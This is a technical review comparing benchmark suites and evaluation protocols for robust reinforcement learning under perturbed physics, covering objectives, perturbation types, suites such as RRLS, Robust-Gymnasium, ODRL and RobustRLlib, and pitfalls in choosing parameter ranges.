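# Benchmarks and protocols for evaluating robust reinforcement learning under perturbed dynamics

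## What a robustness test is meant to measure

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. For robots, most of this happens in a physics simulator because real machines are slow, expensive and easy to break. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and the machine itself changes as joints wear. A replacement part may also weigh more than the original. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of controllers that keep working when the physics differs from the physics they trained in. A robustness test checks whether a trained controller does this. The evaluator changes a physical property in the simulator, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and records how much reward the controller still collects.

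The controller does not learn during the test. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the current benchmark suites, uses this to distinguish robustness from resilience, because a robust controller has to perform well when the dynamics change, without retraining.

### A hopper with adjustable mass and friction

Much of the literature relies on a handful of simulated bodies. One is the hopper, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. According to Farama's documentation page *Hopper*, the controller observes eleven positions and velocities of the body at every step and sets three joint torques, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The documentation of the older library Gym gives the reward at each step as a bonus for staying alive, plus a reward for moving forward, minus 0.001 times the sum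 of the squared torques. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the best hopper policies trained under normal conditions collected a reward of about 3,600 per episode.

The mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function r(s, a), and a transition model p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ once the current state and action are known. A policy π is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and its expected value depends on both the policy and the physics:

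J(π, p) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation averages over randomness, since Gym starts each hopper episode from a slightly different pose, for example, and some policies choose their actions at random. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes early rewards count for more. Learning algorithms need it, but test results are usually plain sums of rewards, with γ set to 1.

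A robustness test varies the transition model p, which ordinary reinforcement learning keeps fixed and so leaves out of the notation. The hopper's nominal environment, for example, has a ground friction of 1.00 and a torso mass of 3.53. Lowering the friction to 0.3 changes p, because the same torque in the same state now leads to a different next state, but the states, actions and reward formula stay the same. The eleven observed numbers do not include friction or mass, so the policy can detect the change only through its effect on the body's movement.

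The uncertainty set P contains all the transition models to which the policy is supposed to be robust. In practice, the evaluator specifies it as parameter ranges. In Zouitine and colleagues' two-parameter set for the hopper, friction and torso mass each range from 0.1 to 3.0. The standard torso mass is 3.53, so the nominal environment lies outside the set rather than near the middle, where one would expect it.

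### Two objectives

A policy has one return for each combination of friction and mass in the set P. Most of the field reduces these returns to a single number in one of two ways, each corresponding to a training objective.

Worst case: max over π of [ min over p in P of J(π, p) ]

Average: max over π of [ mean of J(π, p), with p drawn from a distribution D on P ]

The outer maximum is the business of training. A test holds π fixed and estimates only what stands in the brackets.

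Suppose one hopper policy returns 3,000 at nine friction levels and 300 at the tenth, the slipperiest, while another returns 2,000 at all ten. The first has the higher average, 2,730 against 2,000, but a much lower worst case, 300 against 2,000. Under the worst-case objective, a policy can improve its score only by doing better at the friction level where it does worst. Under the average objective, large enough gains at other levels can offset a collapse at one.

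"Worst case" means the worst environment, not the worst episode. J(π, p) is an average over episodes, so a policy that falls over in one episode out of fifty on every floor can still have a respectable worst-case return.

If the real robot's parameters lie in P and stay fixed during an episode, the worst-case score, which is the minimum over P, is a guaranteed lower bound on its expected return. A tester who tries only finitely many environments may miss that minimum. In their review *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) describe worst-case solutions as conservative, and the score can depend entirely on how wide the evaluator makes P. The average is less sensitive to the boundaries of P but requires a distribution D. Most evaluators use the uniform distribution because it is convenient, but there is no particular reason to expect it to match the variation among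 real floors and torsos. Pinto and colleagues object that the average does not account for risk, and that many policies trained for it are likely to fail in a different environment. They prefer the conditional value at risk, a compromise that averages only the worst α percent of outcomes. It is close to the worst case when α is small and equals the ordinary average when α is 100.

### What counts as changed dynamics

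A hopper can fail even when its physics stays the same. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disruptions by where they enter the loop between controller and environment. Sensor noise makes the policy respond to a state the hopper is not in. A faulty motor delivers a different torque from the one the policy chose. A corrupted reward distorts training but cannot affect a finished policy, which no longer uses rewards. A heavier torso or an icier floor changes the transition model, and the uncertainty set P describes only this last kind of change. External forces, such as a shove to the foot, belong in the same category because they also alter which state follows from a given state and action.

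Actions and dynamics are harder to separate than this sorting suggests. For a policy, a motor that distorts every torque is equivalent to a body that moves differently. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) prove a version of this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. They show that if an adversary takes over the action with some fixed probability, the result is a worst-case problem over a particular set of transition and reward models. They also note that a heavier robot behaves somewhat like a robot with a force pushing against it. Pinto and colleagues make the same argument for friction, which they treat as an extra force at the point of contact.

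These arguments are why people expect a policy trained against pushes or bad motors to do well on a test with altered masses, so they matter for interpreting scores. They suggest that such a policy will do well but don't prove it. An adversary confined to the hopper's motors can only cause movements that those motors can produce, and no choice of torques can reduce the ground's friction. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) similarly argues that restricting the adversary to actions limits the harm it can do, but suits uncertain actions better than persistent disturbances of the dynamics.

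The timing of a perturbation also matters. A static perturbation, such as a robot torso that is 10 percent too heavy, stays the same for a whole episode. A time-varying perturbation, such as a floor with wet patches, can change from step to step, and the worst time-varying perturbation can be harsher than the worst static one. Slow wear usually counts as static. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that ages over months but hardly changes within one short episode.

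### The methods behind the scores

Most robust methods modify a standard learner, called the base algorithm, and three base algorithms are very common. TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action, and uses the lower estimate to curb over-optimism. It also updates the policy less often than the critics. SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), learns a policy that samples actions from a probability distribution, and adds a reward bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable those actions are. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips its objective to remove the incentive for moving the policy far from its previous version in a single update.

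Standard baselines are not trained on altered physics unless somebody adds it, but they are not necessarily equally fragile. Moos and colleagues review proofs by Eysenbach and Levine that maximizing reward plus entropy also raises a lower bound on a worst-case objective, for a suitably transformed reward and for dynamics close to those of training. SAC maximizes reward plus entropy, so it is a slightly odd choice as a "non-robust" baseline.

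The robust methods differ mainly in what they vary during training:

- Domain randomization draws new parameters at random for each episode and otherwise runs the base algorithm as usual. It therefore pursues the average objective.
- RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, trains an adversary that applies forces to the body (for the hopper, a push on the foot) and earns the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates: the policy learns while the adversary stands still, then the other way round.
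- NR-MDP, from Tessler and colleagues, lets an adversary disturb the action. The motors receive (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's action and ā the adversary's, so α = 0 gives back the ordinary problem. Zouitine and colleagues put α on the policy's action instead, which means that a small α is a weak adversary in one paper and a very strong one in the other.
- M2TD3, from Tanabe and colleagues, is a minimax version of TD3. Its critic takes the physical parameters as an extra input, and training nudges the policy towards higher estimated return while nudging the parameters towards lower. It keeps several candidate worst cases at once (five in the standard version), because a single one could get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst.

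The name RARL refers to different algorithms in different papers. The original used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and its adversary applied forces to the body. When Tanabe and colleagues used RARL as a comparison, they replaced TRPO with DDPG, the forerunner of TD3, and had the adversary choose physical parameters instead. *Taming the Adversary* adds that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. A poor RARL score may therefore reflect a problem in training rather than a weakness of force adversaries in general.

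Tanabe and colleagues' results suggest that a method's scores reflect its objective on some tasks but not all. On a four-legged robot with two uncertain masses, M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return, about 4,130 to domain randomization's 1,640, but domain randomization had the higher average, 6,320 to 5,440. The two objectives would predict this trade-off, but it did not appear on the hopper with uncertain friction and torso mass, where M2TD3 led both in the worst case, 533 to 468, and on average, 2,510 to 1,890. Even M2TD3's return on the hopper fell to about a fifth of its average in the worst environment.

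### Testing before 2024

The basic test design goes back at least to Pinto and colleagues in 2017. They trained 50 policies per task, from different random seeds, with RARL and with plain TRPO at the standard masses and frictions. They then tested the policies across a range of torso masses and a range of frictions. For the hopper and a two-legged running robot, they also varied both together and plotted the results as heatmaps. The TRPO policies lost a lot of return once friction moved away from its training value, and the RARL policies lost less. In a separate experiment, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it.

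This was much more thorough than testing only in the training environment, but the comparison included only one baseline, which was not designed to be robust. The choice of tasks also mattered. Pinto and colleagues sensibly left their swimming robot out of the sweeps because changes in mass hardly affected it, which also shows that robustness to mass can depend as much on the robot's body as on its policy.

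Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues publicly released the Real-World RL suite with their 2020 paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The suite adds delays, noise, safety constraints and altered physics to four simulated bodies. In one experiment, they trained policies under normal conditions, then tested them while varying one parameter at a time, such as pole length or ground friction. In many instances the policy failed completely.

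Their other experiments on altered physics measured how well an algorithm learns while the physics keeps changing, rather than how well a finished policy copes with such changes. The parameters changed between episodes while the policy was still learning, over ranges of four sizes. For the pole, whose normal length is 1.0, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning. In the announcement, *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) explain that the team chose the default perturbations to handicap the best learning algorithms of the time, so the ranges may not reflect how much real robots vary.

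By 2022 there were many robust methods but no agreed way to rank them. Moos and colleagues ended their review that year by pointing out that most papers compared new robust methods only with non-robust ones, that the field had no consistent measure of robustness, and that experiments typically varied just a few physical parameters. They called for existing methods to be evaluated on a common set of benchmark tasks. Tanabe and colleagues did compare several robust methods with one another that year, on 19 tasks and a regular grid of ten values per parameter, but they used their own test bed rather than a common benchmark.

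Zouitine and colleagues cite the review as their reason for building RRLS, which reuses many of Tanabe and colleagues' parameter ranges. Gu and colleagues give much the same reason for Robust-Gymnasium, saying that researchers tended to evaluate robust policies in one-off environments, sometimes over-fitted to the method they were proposing. Both suites are still young, and the revised version of the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) rates them as less mature and less widely used than general machine-learning robustness libraries.

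## Choosing a benchmark suite

A published suite lets other people rerun the same conditions and compare numbers. This is a better reason to use one than the work it saves, since anyone can build a robustness test by hand in MuJoCo, where overwriting a body's mass takes a few lines of code. The suites published since 2024 are not interchangeable, because they perturb different things and some of their experiments change the physics even during training, which affects the meaning of a score more than the number of tasks does.

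Most benchmark suites follow the interface of Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. A test program calls `reset` to start an episode, then calls `step` repeatedly, passing in the policy's action and getting back the next observation, the reward and two flags that mark the end of the episode. The suites differ in where they insert the perturbation into this loop. Several use wrappers, which are layers of code around an environment that alter its inputs or outputs.

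### Setting masses and frictions directly

RRLS, from June 2024, is the narrowest suite, with six MuJoCo tasks: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-dimensional running robot called HalfCheetah, a four-legged ant, a humanoid that must stand up from the floor, and a cart that balances a pole. The pole task has four observed values and one motor command, while the humanoid task has 376 observed values and 17 motor commands.

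Zouitine and colleagues added two methods to each environment: `get_params` returns the current physical parameters, and `set_params` writes new ones into the physics engine. According to the README by SuReLI, the research team that hosts the code, the evaluator passes new values to `reset` for a static perturbation and calls `set_params` during an episode for a time-varying one. Both `reset` and `step` also return the parameter values, so a test script can log the values actually used rather than those requested. The README's examples spell the ant's torso mass both `torso_mass` and `torsomass`, so it's worth printing the parameter names before relying on them.

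Each task comes with ready-made uncertainty sets. The smallest vary one friction coefficient or mass, and the larger ones add parameters for other body parts. The hopper's sets start with ground friction, then add torso mass, then thigh mass. Zouitine and colleagues write that every environment has sets with one, two and three parameters, but their list includes only the first two sizes for the pole. All the sets are limited to masses and frictions, so none covers weak motors, stronger gravity or a longer leg.

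A second family of sets reproduces the forces from Pinto and colleagues' RARL. The hopper's set has two force components on the foot, and the ant's has six across the torso and the two front legs. In the code, a force is another parameter with lower and upper limits.

Three wrappers turn these environments into training or test problems:

- `DomainRandomization` applies the method of that name, drawing uniformly over the set unless the user supplies another rule.
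- `DynamicAdversarial` enlarges the action space so that a second player can choose the physical parameters, within the limits of the set, while the policy acts.
- `ProbabilisticActionRobust` mixes the policy's action with an adversary's. The name is a little misleading, because the wrapper computes a weighted sum of the two actions, as in Tessler and colleagues' NR-MDP. It does not hand over control at random.

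For a fixed protocol, the important function is `generate_evaluation_set`, which takes an environment, the parameter ranges and the number of grid values per parameter, and returns a list of perturbed environments. Three values for each of three parameters give 27 environments. The ready-made lists use ten values per parameter, so a three-parameter list has 1,000. Ten values for each of the ant's six force components would give a million environments, each with a constant push, so the force sets make more sense with an adversary than with a grid.

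RRLS is the natural choice for measuring how a finished policy's return varies over a stated range of masses and frictions, including the lowest return on the grid. Zouitine and colleagues also used it to test TD3 and four methods built on TD3 (domain randomization, NR-MDP, RARL and M2TD3), so a new TD3-based method already has baselines.

### Disruptions at every point of the loop

Robust-Gymnasium, published at ICLR 2025, is much broader. Gu and colleagues assembled more than sixty tasks from eleven existing collections, including the MuJoCo bodies, mazes, robot arms, a kitchen, dexterous hands and humanoids. Some tasks add safety limits, and others split control of one body among several cooperating controllers. The *Overview* page of the online documentation gives the total as at least 170 tasks. Part of the gap may come from counting versions of a task separately, since the paper lists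 up to four versions of the same MuJoCo task.

The component that introduces a perturbation is a disruptor. There is one for observations and rewards, one for actions and one for the environment, and they can work in four modes:

- Random disturbance adds noise, by default Gaussian or uniform.
- Adversarial disturbance leaves the choice to an algorithm that tries to lower the policy's performance.
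- Internal dynamic shift changes the robot, for example the length of its torso.
- External disturbance changes the surroundings, such as the wind or the friction. One door-opening task adds a second robot arm that gets in the way.

Every disruptor can use the first two modes, but only the environment disruptor can use the last two. The evaluator also decides whether the disruptor acts at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments.

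In Robust-Gymnasium, the test program packs the policy's action together with a configuration object, which holds the disruptor's settings, and passes both to `step`. The perturbation is generated during the episode, so the configuration and the random seed have to be saved with every score. In RRLS, the perturbed environments exist before the episode starts, and anyone can inspect the list. Gu and colleagues recommend progressing from easy to hard in Robust-Gymnasium, with random noise before adversaries and simple bodies before humanoids, but this is less specific than a standard list of test conditions.

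Far fewer than sixty of Robust-Gymnasium's tasks are listed with changed physics. The paper's overview marks environment disruptions only for the MuJoCo bodies and for robosuite, a collection of robot-arm tasks. In the detailed task lists, only ten MuJoCo tasks have an entry for robust dynamics. The hands and the Fetch robot arm have noise on observations, actions and rewards instead. An evaluator who wants to change masses or body lengths therefore has ten listed bodies to choose from, compared with six in RRLS.

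### Changes seen in training and changes held back

Gu and colleagues distinguish two evaluation settings. In the in-training setting, the disruptor acts during both training and testing. In the post-training setting, it acts only during testing.

Only the post-training setting can test robustness to a change that the policy did not encounter in training. Suppose a hopper trains on floors whose friction varies from episode to episode, and is then tested on the same range of floors. A high return shows that the algorithm found a gait for those floors, but not how the hopper would perform on a floor outside the range or with a heavier torso. Because the training and test conditions come from the same distribution, this is an ordinary test on a harder task.

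In-training results are still useful for robots that learn on real hardware, with noisy sensors and unreliable motors from the first day, because their builders need to know whether an algorithm learns anything under those conditions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' learning experiments with constantly changing physics provide results of this kind, which are not evidence about how a frozen policy would perform.

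Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah and added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, to either the observations or the actions. Performance fell as the noise grew, and it fell especially quickly when PPO had trained without noise. Since only the training differed, a table that mixes in-training and post-training scores would compare training regimes as much as methods. Disturbance in training can even improve performance, as it did for PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, on a two-legged walker.

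The labels are not fully reliable, so readers should check when each disturbance was switched on. In one supplementary experiment under the heading "post-training", Gu and colleagues reversed the definition by training PPO with noisy rewards and then testing it in clean environments. Corrupting rewards only at test time would have had no effect.

Whether a change is unseen also depends on the method. Friction at 0.8 times its normal value is new to a plain PPO policy trained only at normal friction, but not to one trained with domain randomization over 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, even though the evaluator's disruptor was off during training in both cases. A post-training score should therefore be reported with the method's own training ranges.

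### Gravity, wind and body shape

Gu and colleagues come closest to testing changed physics in their experiments with Occupancy-Matching Policy Optimization (OMPO), a 2024 method for learning while the policy and the dynamics shift. They ran OMPO on the ant with changing gravity and wind, and on the hopper with changing torso and foot lengths. In both cases it did significantly worse than in a stationary environment.

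This is weaker evidence about robustness than it may look. Both experiments, like the paper's others on changed environments, used the in-training setting, so the paper has no post-training scores for changed physics. The suite can run a post-training test, but the evaluator will have to produce the baselines too. OMPO was also the only method tested on these two tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to OMPO. An ant under nearly doubled gravity might run more slowly however well it is controlled. Gu and colleagues used three training seeds for single-controller tasks and five for tasks with several controllers. They mostly show learning curves, which don't give the return at each gravity or body length, so readers can't get a worst-case return from them.

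The settings are hard to reconstruct as well. For the ant, the changing gravity follows

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 · sin(0.5 · i)

which swings between normal gravity (9.81) and twice that. The text describes i as the number of the training step, but the code names the same variable as an episode counter. One full swing takes about 13 counts. If i counts episodes, gravity stays constant within each episode and the perturbation is static. If it counts steps, gravity rises and falls some 80 times in a 1,000-step episode, which is an entirely different test. For the hopper, the paper refers the reader to a formula labelled for the walker, with body lengths that don't match the hopper's starting range. Anyone who wants to repeat these experiments should go by the code.

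Two further experiments changed the scene rather than the physics. One varied the distance to a door and the height of its handle together, and the other did the same with a block's position and colour. RSC, a method designed to resist such misleading correlations, had a steadier reward during training than two other robust methods, though it may be slow to train.

The remaining experiments concern noise and attacks. PPO on the ant lost more reward when perturbations came every 50 steps than when they came every 100. Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary. Given the current state and reward in a text prompt, the model returned a falsified state, which lowered PPO's performance more than uniform noise did. These results show how flexible the disruptors are, but they don't measure robustness to changed dynamics.

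### When the policy can practise first

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) tests adaptation to changed dynamics rather than robustness to them. Its source and target domains share states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition model. The learner gets plenty of data from the source and a small amount from the target, and is scored on its return in the target. In the main experiments, algorithms took a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target.

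The source and target domains can each be online, where the learner interacts with the environment, or offline, where it has only a fixed set of recorded data, which gives four settings. The benchmark limits offline target data to 5,000 recorded steps for most tasks and 10,000 for the mazes, because with more data a learner might not need the source domain.

All of this measures adaptation, or resilience in Zouitine and colleagues' terms, rather than robustness.

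The perturbations are well organized. Four MuJoCo bodies have 20 changed versions each, with different friction, gravity or limb sizes, or with joints restricted to imitate a breakage. There are also 18 maze layouts and 24 tasks with a damaged or shrunken robot hand. The mazes count as changed dynamics because moving a wall changes which state follows an action, even though the ant's body stays the same. Each task's name encodes most of the condition, which makes the condition easy to cite. For example, `hopper-kinematic-footjnt-medium` is a hopper with a moderately restricted foot joint.

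An evaluator can use these environments for a robustness test by training in the source environment and testing the frozen policy in the target. The published scores would be useless for comparison, because those methods used target data. Each task also has only one target environment, so an evaluator would need to combine several tasks to form an uncertainty set and measure worst-case performance.

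Lyu and colleagues found that performance in the source domain was a poor guide to performance in the target. On an ant with halved friction, the adaptation method VGDF did well in the target but badly in the source, while another, DARC, learned a fairly effective policy in the source but struggled in the target. They compared only a few algorithms on two tasks, and those algorithms were adapting as they went, but the finding is still a reason not to choose among policies by their nominal return.

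### Writing a perturbation down in full

The newest suite, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), appeared on October 26, 2026. It emphasizes algorithms, which the earlier suites mostly left to their users. The library has 23 algorithms under one interface, six standard and 17 robust. The 17 include two versions each of RARL and domain randomization, built on different base algorithms. These are the only two robust methods it shares with RRLS, because it lacks M2TD3 and NR-MDP. Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi worked on both Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib, and RobustRLlib keeps Robust-Gymnasium's interface for random noise.

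For an evaluator, the most useful part is the notation. Chen and colleagues describe every perturbation with a specification tuple, a list of seven fields. One of their test conditions shoves the hopper's torso at regular intervals, and in this notation it looks roughly like this:

| Field | What it fixes | The shove |
|---|---|---|
| Source | where the change enters the loop | dynamics |
| Factor | the quantity that changes | force on the torso |
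| Mode | how the change is constructed | non-stationary |
| Magnitude | how far it departs from normal | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | when random values are redrawn | a new random direction, forwards or backwards, for each shove |
| Schedule (optional) | when the change is active and how it develops | 12 steps out of every 250 |
| Seed | the random draws | any recorded number |

The source of a perturbation can be the dynamics, the observation, the action, the reward or cost, latency (delays in sensing or acting), or the semantics of the scene, such as lighting or goal position. The mode can be stochastic, adversarial, parametric (a stated value or multiplier), non-stationary, or a composition of several changes. Each completed tuple defines one perturbation configuration.

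The fields are there because short descriptions are ambiguous. "Motors at 80 percent strength" could mean a motor that is weak from the first step to the last, or one that weakens gradually over 1,000 steps. RobustRLlib includes both, as well as a motor whose strength oscillates between 80 and 120 percent. These conditions share a source and a factor, so a reader needs the schedule field, not just the number 0.8, to tell them apart.

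The tuple doesn't specify the task, the environment version or the simulator version, so papers still have to report these separately. The same tuple, such as a 20 percent cut in gravity, creates a different test for each robot.

This also explains the suite's headline figure of 273 perturbation configurations. The main grid has 220, split evenly between online and offline methods. Both halves include the same 72 changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength on three MuJoCo bodies. Another 44 configurations are 22 hopper settings, each counted once for online and once for offline methods. The total reflects the size of the study but overstates the variety of perturbations. Even so, no other suite here has a comparable grid of gravity, motor and body-shape changes for a frozen policy.

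By default, Chen and colleagues train each method on the nominal task with its own procedure, freeze the final policy, and only then apply the perturbations, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. They apply corrupted and delayed rewards during training instead. Methods such as domain randomization still vary the physics during training as part of their own procedure. On average, the robust methods scored higher than the standard ones in the main grid.

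Chen and colleagues handle unseen changes more carefully in their tests with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Three of the five methods tested train with randomized physics. The test conditions are sorted by their position relative to a reference range: six inside it, 18 on its boundary and five beyond it, plus flat and rough ground with nothing changed. Other suites would benefit from the same sorting because it lets readers see which conditions require extrapolation.

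RobustRLlib's adversarial mode covers only observations and actions, which isn't apparent from its list of modes. One operator searches for a misleading observation, and the others apply a fixed rule to the action, such as subtracting part of the command the policy has just chosen. None searches for the worst mass or friction, so RRLS's adversarial wrapper is the better starting point for that.

The same tuples also work outside MuJoCo. Chen and colleagues wrote adapters, which translate a tuple into a particular simulator's commands, for the robot simulator Isaac Lab and for a model that controls two robot arms from camera images. They also tested one hopper with altered friction, masses, motors, pushes, noise and delays all at once.

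### Other suites and the state of the code

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) is easy to pick by mistake because its full title contains "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning", the phrase that gave RARL its name, but it applies no forces and does not alter the physics. Instead, it perturbs observations before they reach the policy and can then pass them through a defence that tries to clean them up, for example by averaging the last three observations. The paper tests 192 combinations of attack and defence on a moon-landing task and a highway-driving task, and some of the defences did more harm than the attacks. The benchmark suits someone worried about sensor tampering, but its rankings are little guide to how well a policy would control a robot with a heavier torso.

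Among other libraries, IRT SystemX's *ADARO-RL* collects adversarial attacks and has scripts to train, attack and adversarially retrain a policy. CARL is older and more relevant to perturbed dynamics. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes it as a set of configurable extensions to well-known environments for testing generalization. Lyu and colleagues explain that CARL lets the dynamics or rewards change between episodes, without separate source and target domains. It suits studies of performance across a distribution of conditions. The 2020 Real-World RL suite is still relevant for delays, which RRLS, ODRL and Robust-Gymnasium don't cover, according to Chen and colleagues' comparison.

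It is hard to tell how well the main repositories are maintained. The Ecosyste.ms entry for RRLS lists 20 stars, one open issue and a last code change on December 24, 2024, but it was captured about an hour after that change, so it can't show whether work continued. The RRLS README still describes pip installation as coming with Gymnasium 1.0. Robust-Gymnasium has an installable package, but its installation page describes the software as still under development. Lyu and colleagues promised in their paper to maintain ODRL actively. RobustRLlib is less than two months old and has no track record yet.

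With code this young, it makes sense to record the exact suite revision and the Gymnasium and MuJoCo versions, and to run a known policy in the nominal environment first. If the policy doesn't get its usual return, the perturbed scores aren't worth collecting yet.

### Matching the suite to the question

| The evaluator's question | Suite | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How does a frozen policy's return vary over a range of masses and frictions, and where is it lowest? | RRLS, with an evaluation grid | Six tasks; no ready-made sets for gravity, motors or body shape |
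| How does a policy cope with an adversary that chooses masses, frictions or pushes? | RRLS, with the adversarial wrapper | The evaluator has to train the adversary |
| Can an algorithm learn while sensors, motors or surroundings misbehave? | Robust-Gymnasium, in-training | The result does not show robustness to unseen changes |
| Does a finished policy tolerate sensor or motor noise on many kinds of robot? | Robust-Gymnasium, post-training | Ten listed MuJoCo tasks for changed dynamics; no published post-training scores for them |
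| How quickly can a policy adapt, given a little data from the changed environment? | ODRL | Scores measure adaptation |
| How do many robust methods compare under changed gravity, motors, body shape or delays, alone or combined? | RobustRLlib | No adversary over physical parameters; no M2TD3 or NR-MDP |
| How well does a policy generalize when the physics varies between episodes? | CARL | Designed for generalization, not worst cases |
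| Can someone mislead the policy by tampering with its observations? | RoAd-RL | The physics never changes |

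## Deciding what to perturb and by how much

A suite supplies the code for changing the physics, but the evaluator must choose which quantities to change and by how much. These choices can reverse a ranking. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) compared plain PPO with four robust methods on a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload on a cable. The four included their own method, RAPO, which builds on PPO and trains more often in the simulated environments where the policy does badly. With payloads and cables from the training range, PPO followed the planned path most closely, with an error of 7.5 cm, compared with 7.6 cm for RAPO. Kim and Sreenath then doubled the heaviest payload, the longest cable and the largest random forces. PPO now had the largest error of the five, 18.2 cm, and crashed in 40 percent of flights. RAPO's error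 rose only to 9.4 cm, and it never crashed.

### Which quantities to change

A good starting point is a list of ways the real robot could differ from the simulated one, including differences other than mass and friction. Chen and colleagues tested their two strongest methods on a hopper with altered physics, noisy motors and delayed actions, first separately and then together. Altered physics lowered the score the most of the three, but a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) was enough to reduce it by about two-thirds, because a hopper that reacts late falls over. Combining all three lowered the score more than any one of them did alone.

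Some perturbations on the list may be the same test. Making every part of a robot 25 percent heavier, with its rotational inertia to match, is nearly equivalent to cutting every motor to 80 percent of its strength, so a grid that includes both counts one difficulty twice.

Mass and rotational inertia, which is a body's resistance to spinning, are separate parameters in MuJoCo. Overwriting only the torso's mass therefore makes it harder to lift but no harder to spin about its own centre. Kim and Sreenath vary the two separately, which helps identify what a policy is sensitive to, but a heavier replacement part would normally change both. "Friction" is also ambiguous, because Lyu and colleagues scale all of MuJoCo's friction components together, whereas another study might change only the resistance to sliding.

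A force perturbation needs a specified duration as well as a size. The force sets in RRLS limit every component to 3 newtons, whether the robot is an ant with a torso of 0.33 kg or a humanoid with one of 8.32 kg. Chen and colleagues push the hopper with 60 newtons, twenty times that limit, but for only 12 of every 250 steps. This gives an impulse of about 5.8 newton-seconds every two seconds, close to the 6 newton-seconds from a constant push of 3 newtons. The two tests still differ in where and how suddenly they apply the force.

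### Published ranges on one scale

Some papers give ranges in physical units and others give multiples of the nominal value. The table converts a selection of these ranges to multiples, so 1 always means the nominal environment.

| Source | What changes | Published values (nominal) | Multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouitine and colleagues | Ant, torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 (0.33) | 0.3 to 9.1 |
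| | Ant, front left leg mass | 0.01 to 3.0 (0.04) | 0.25 to 75 |
| | Hopper, friction | 0.1 to 3.0 (1.00) | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| | Hopper, torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 (3.53) | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| | HalfCheetah, torso mass | 0.1 to 7.0 (6.36) | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| | Walker, torso mass | 0.1 to 5.0 (3.53) | 0.03 to 1.4 |
| | Humanoid, torso mass | 0.1 to 16.0 (8.32) | 0.01 to 1.9 |
| | Pole mass on the cart | 1.0 to 31.0 (4.90) | 0.2 to 6.3 |
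| Chen and colleagues | Main locomotion grid: gravity, body shape, motor strength | given as multiples | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| | Hopper, combined test: part masses | given as multiples | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| | Pusher arm, combined test: part masses | given as multiples | 0.03 to 32 |
| Kim and Sreenath | Walker: mass, inertia, friction, motor torque | given as multiples | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Four MuJoCo robots: friction, gravity | given as multiples | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 |

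RRLS varies torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 for both the ant and the hopper. Because their normal masses differ, the ant's torso can become nine times as heavy as normal, while the hopper's can only become lighter. The ant's front left leg can reach 75 times its normal mass, which is nine times the normal mass of the ant's torso.

RRLS's ready-made test lists make this more extreme because they space ten values per parameter evenly in physical units. If the values include both ends of the range, the lightest front left leg has a quarter of its normal mass, and the next lightest has more than eight times its normal mass. None of the 1,000 environments in the ant's three-parameter list has that leg within a factor of two of normal. The front right leg's values are nearly as skewed, so both front legs have more than five times their normal mass in about four-fifths of the environments. An average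 over the list therefore mostly reflects performance with those heavy legs. Spacing the values by equal ratios, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times normal, avoids this problem and treats halving and doubling as changes of the same size.

The choice between ratios and differences also affects severity labels. Chen and colleagues sort their conditions into four levels, Q1 to Q4, by distance from the nominal value. For motor strength in an arm-reaching task, Q1 is 0.4 times normal, Q3 is 0.1 times and Q4 is 2 times. Doubling is the largest of these three changes by difference but the smallest by ratio. For the hopper, Q1 means 0.9 or 1.1 times normal, so a Q1 score pooled over tasks mixes 10 percent changes with a 60 percent cut.

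### A set that leaves out the normal robot

In Zouitine and colleagues' paper, the range for the hopper's torso mass goes up to only 85 percent of the nominal value. SuReLI's README lists the code's limits for the ant, which match the paper, but doesn't list the hopper's. An evaluator should print the hopper's limits from the installed version before using them.

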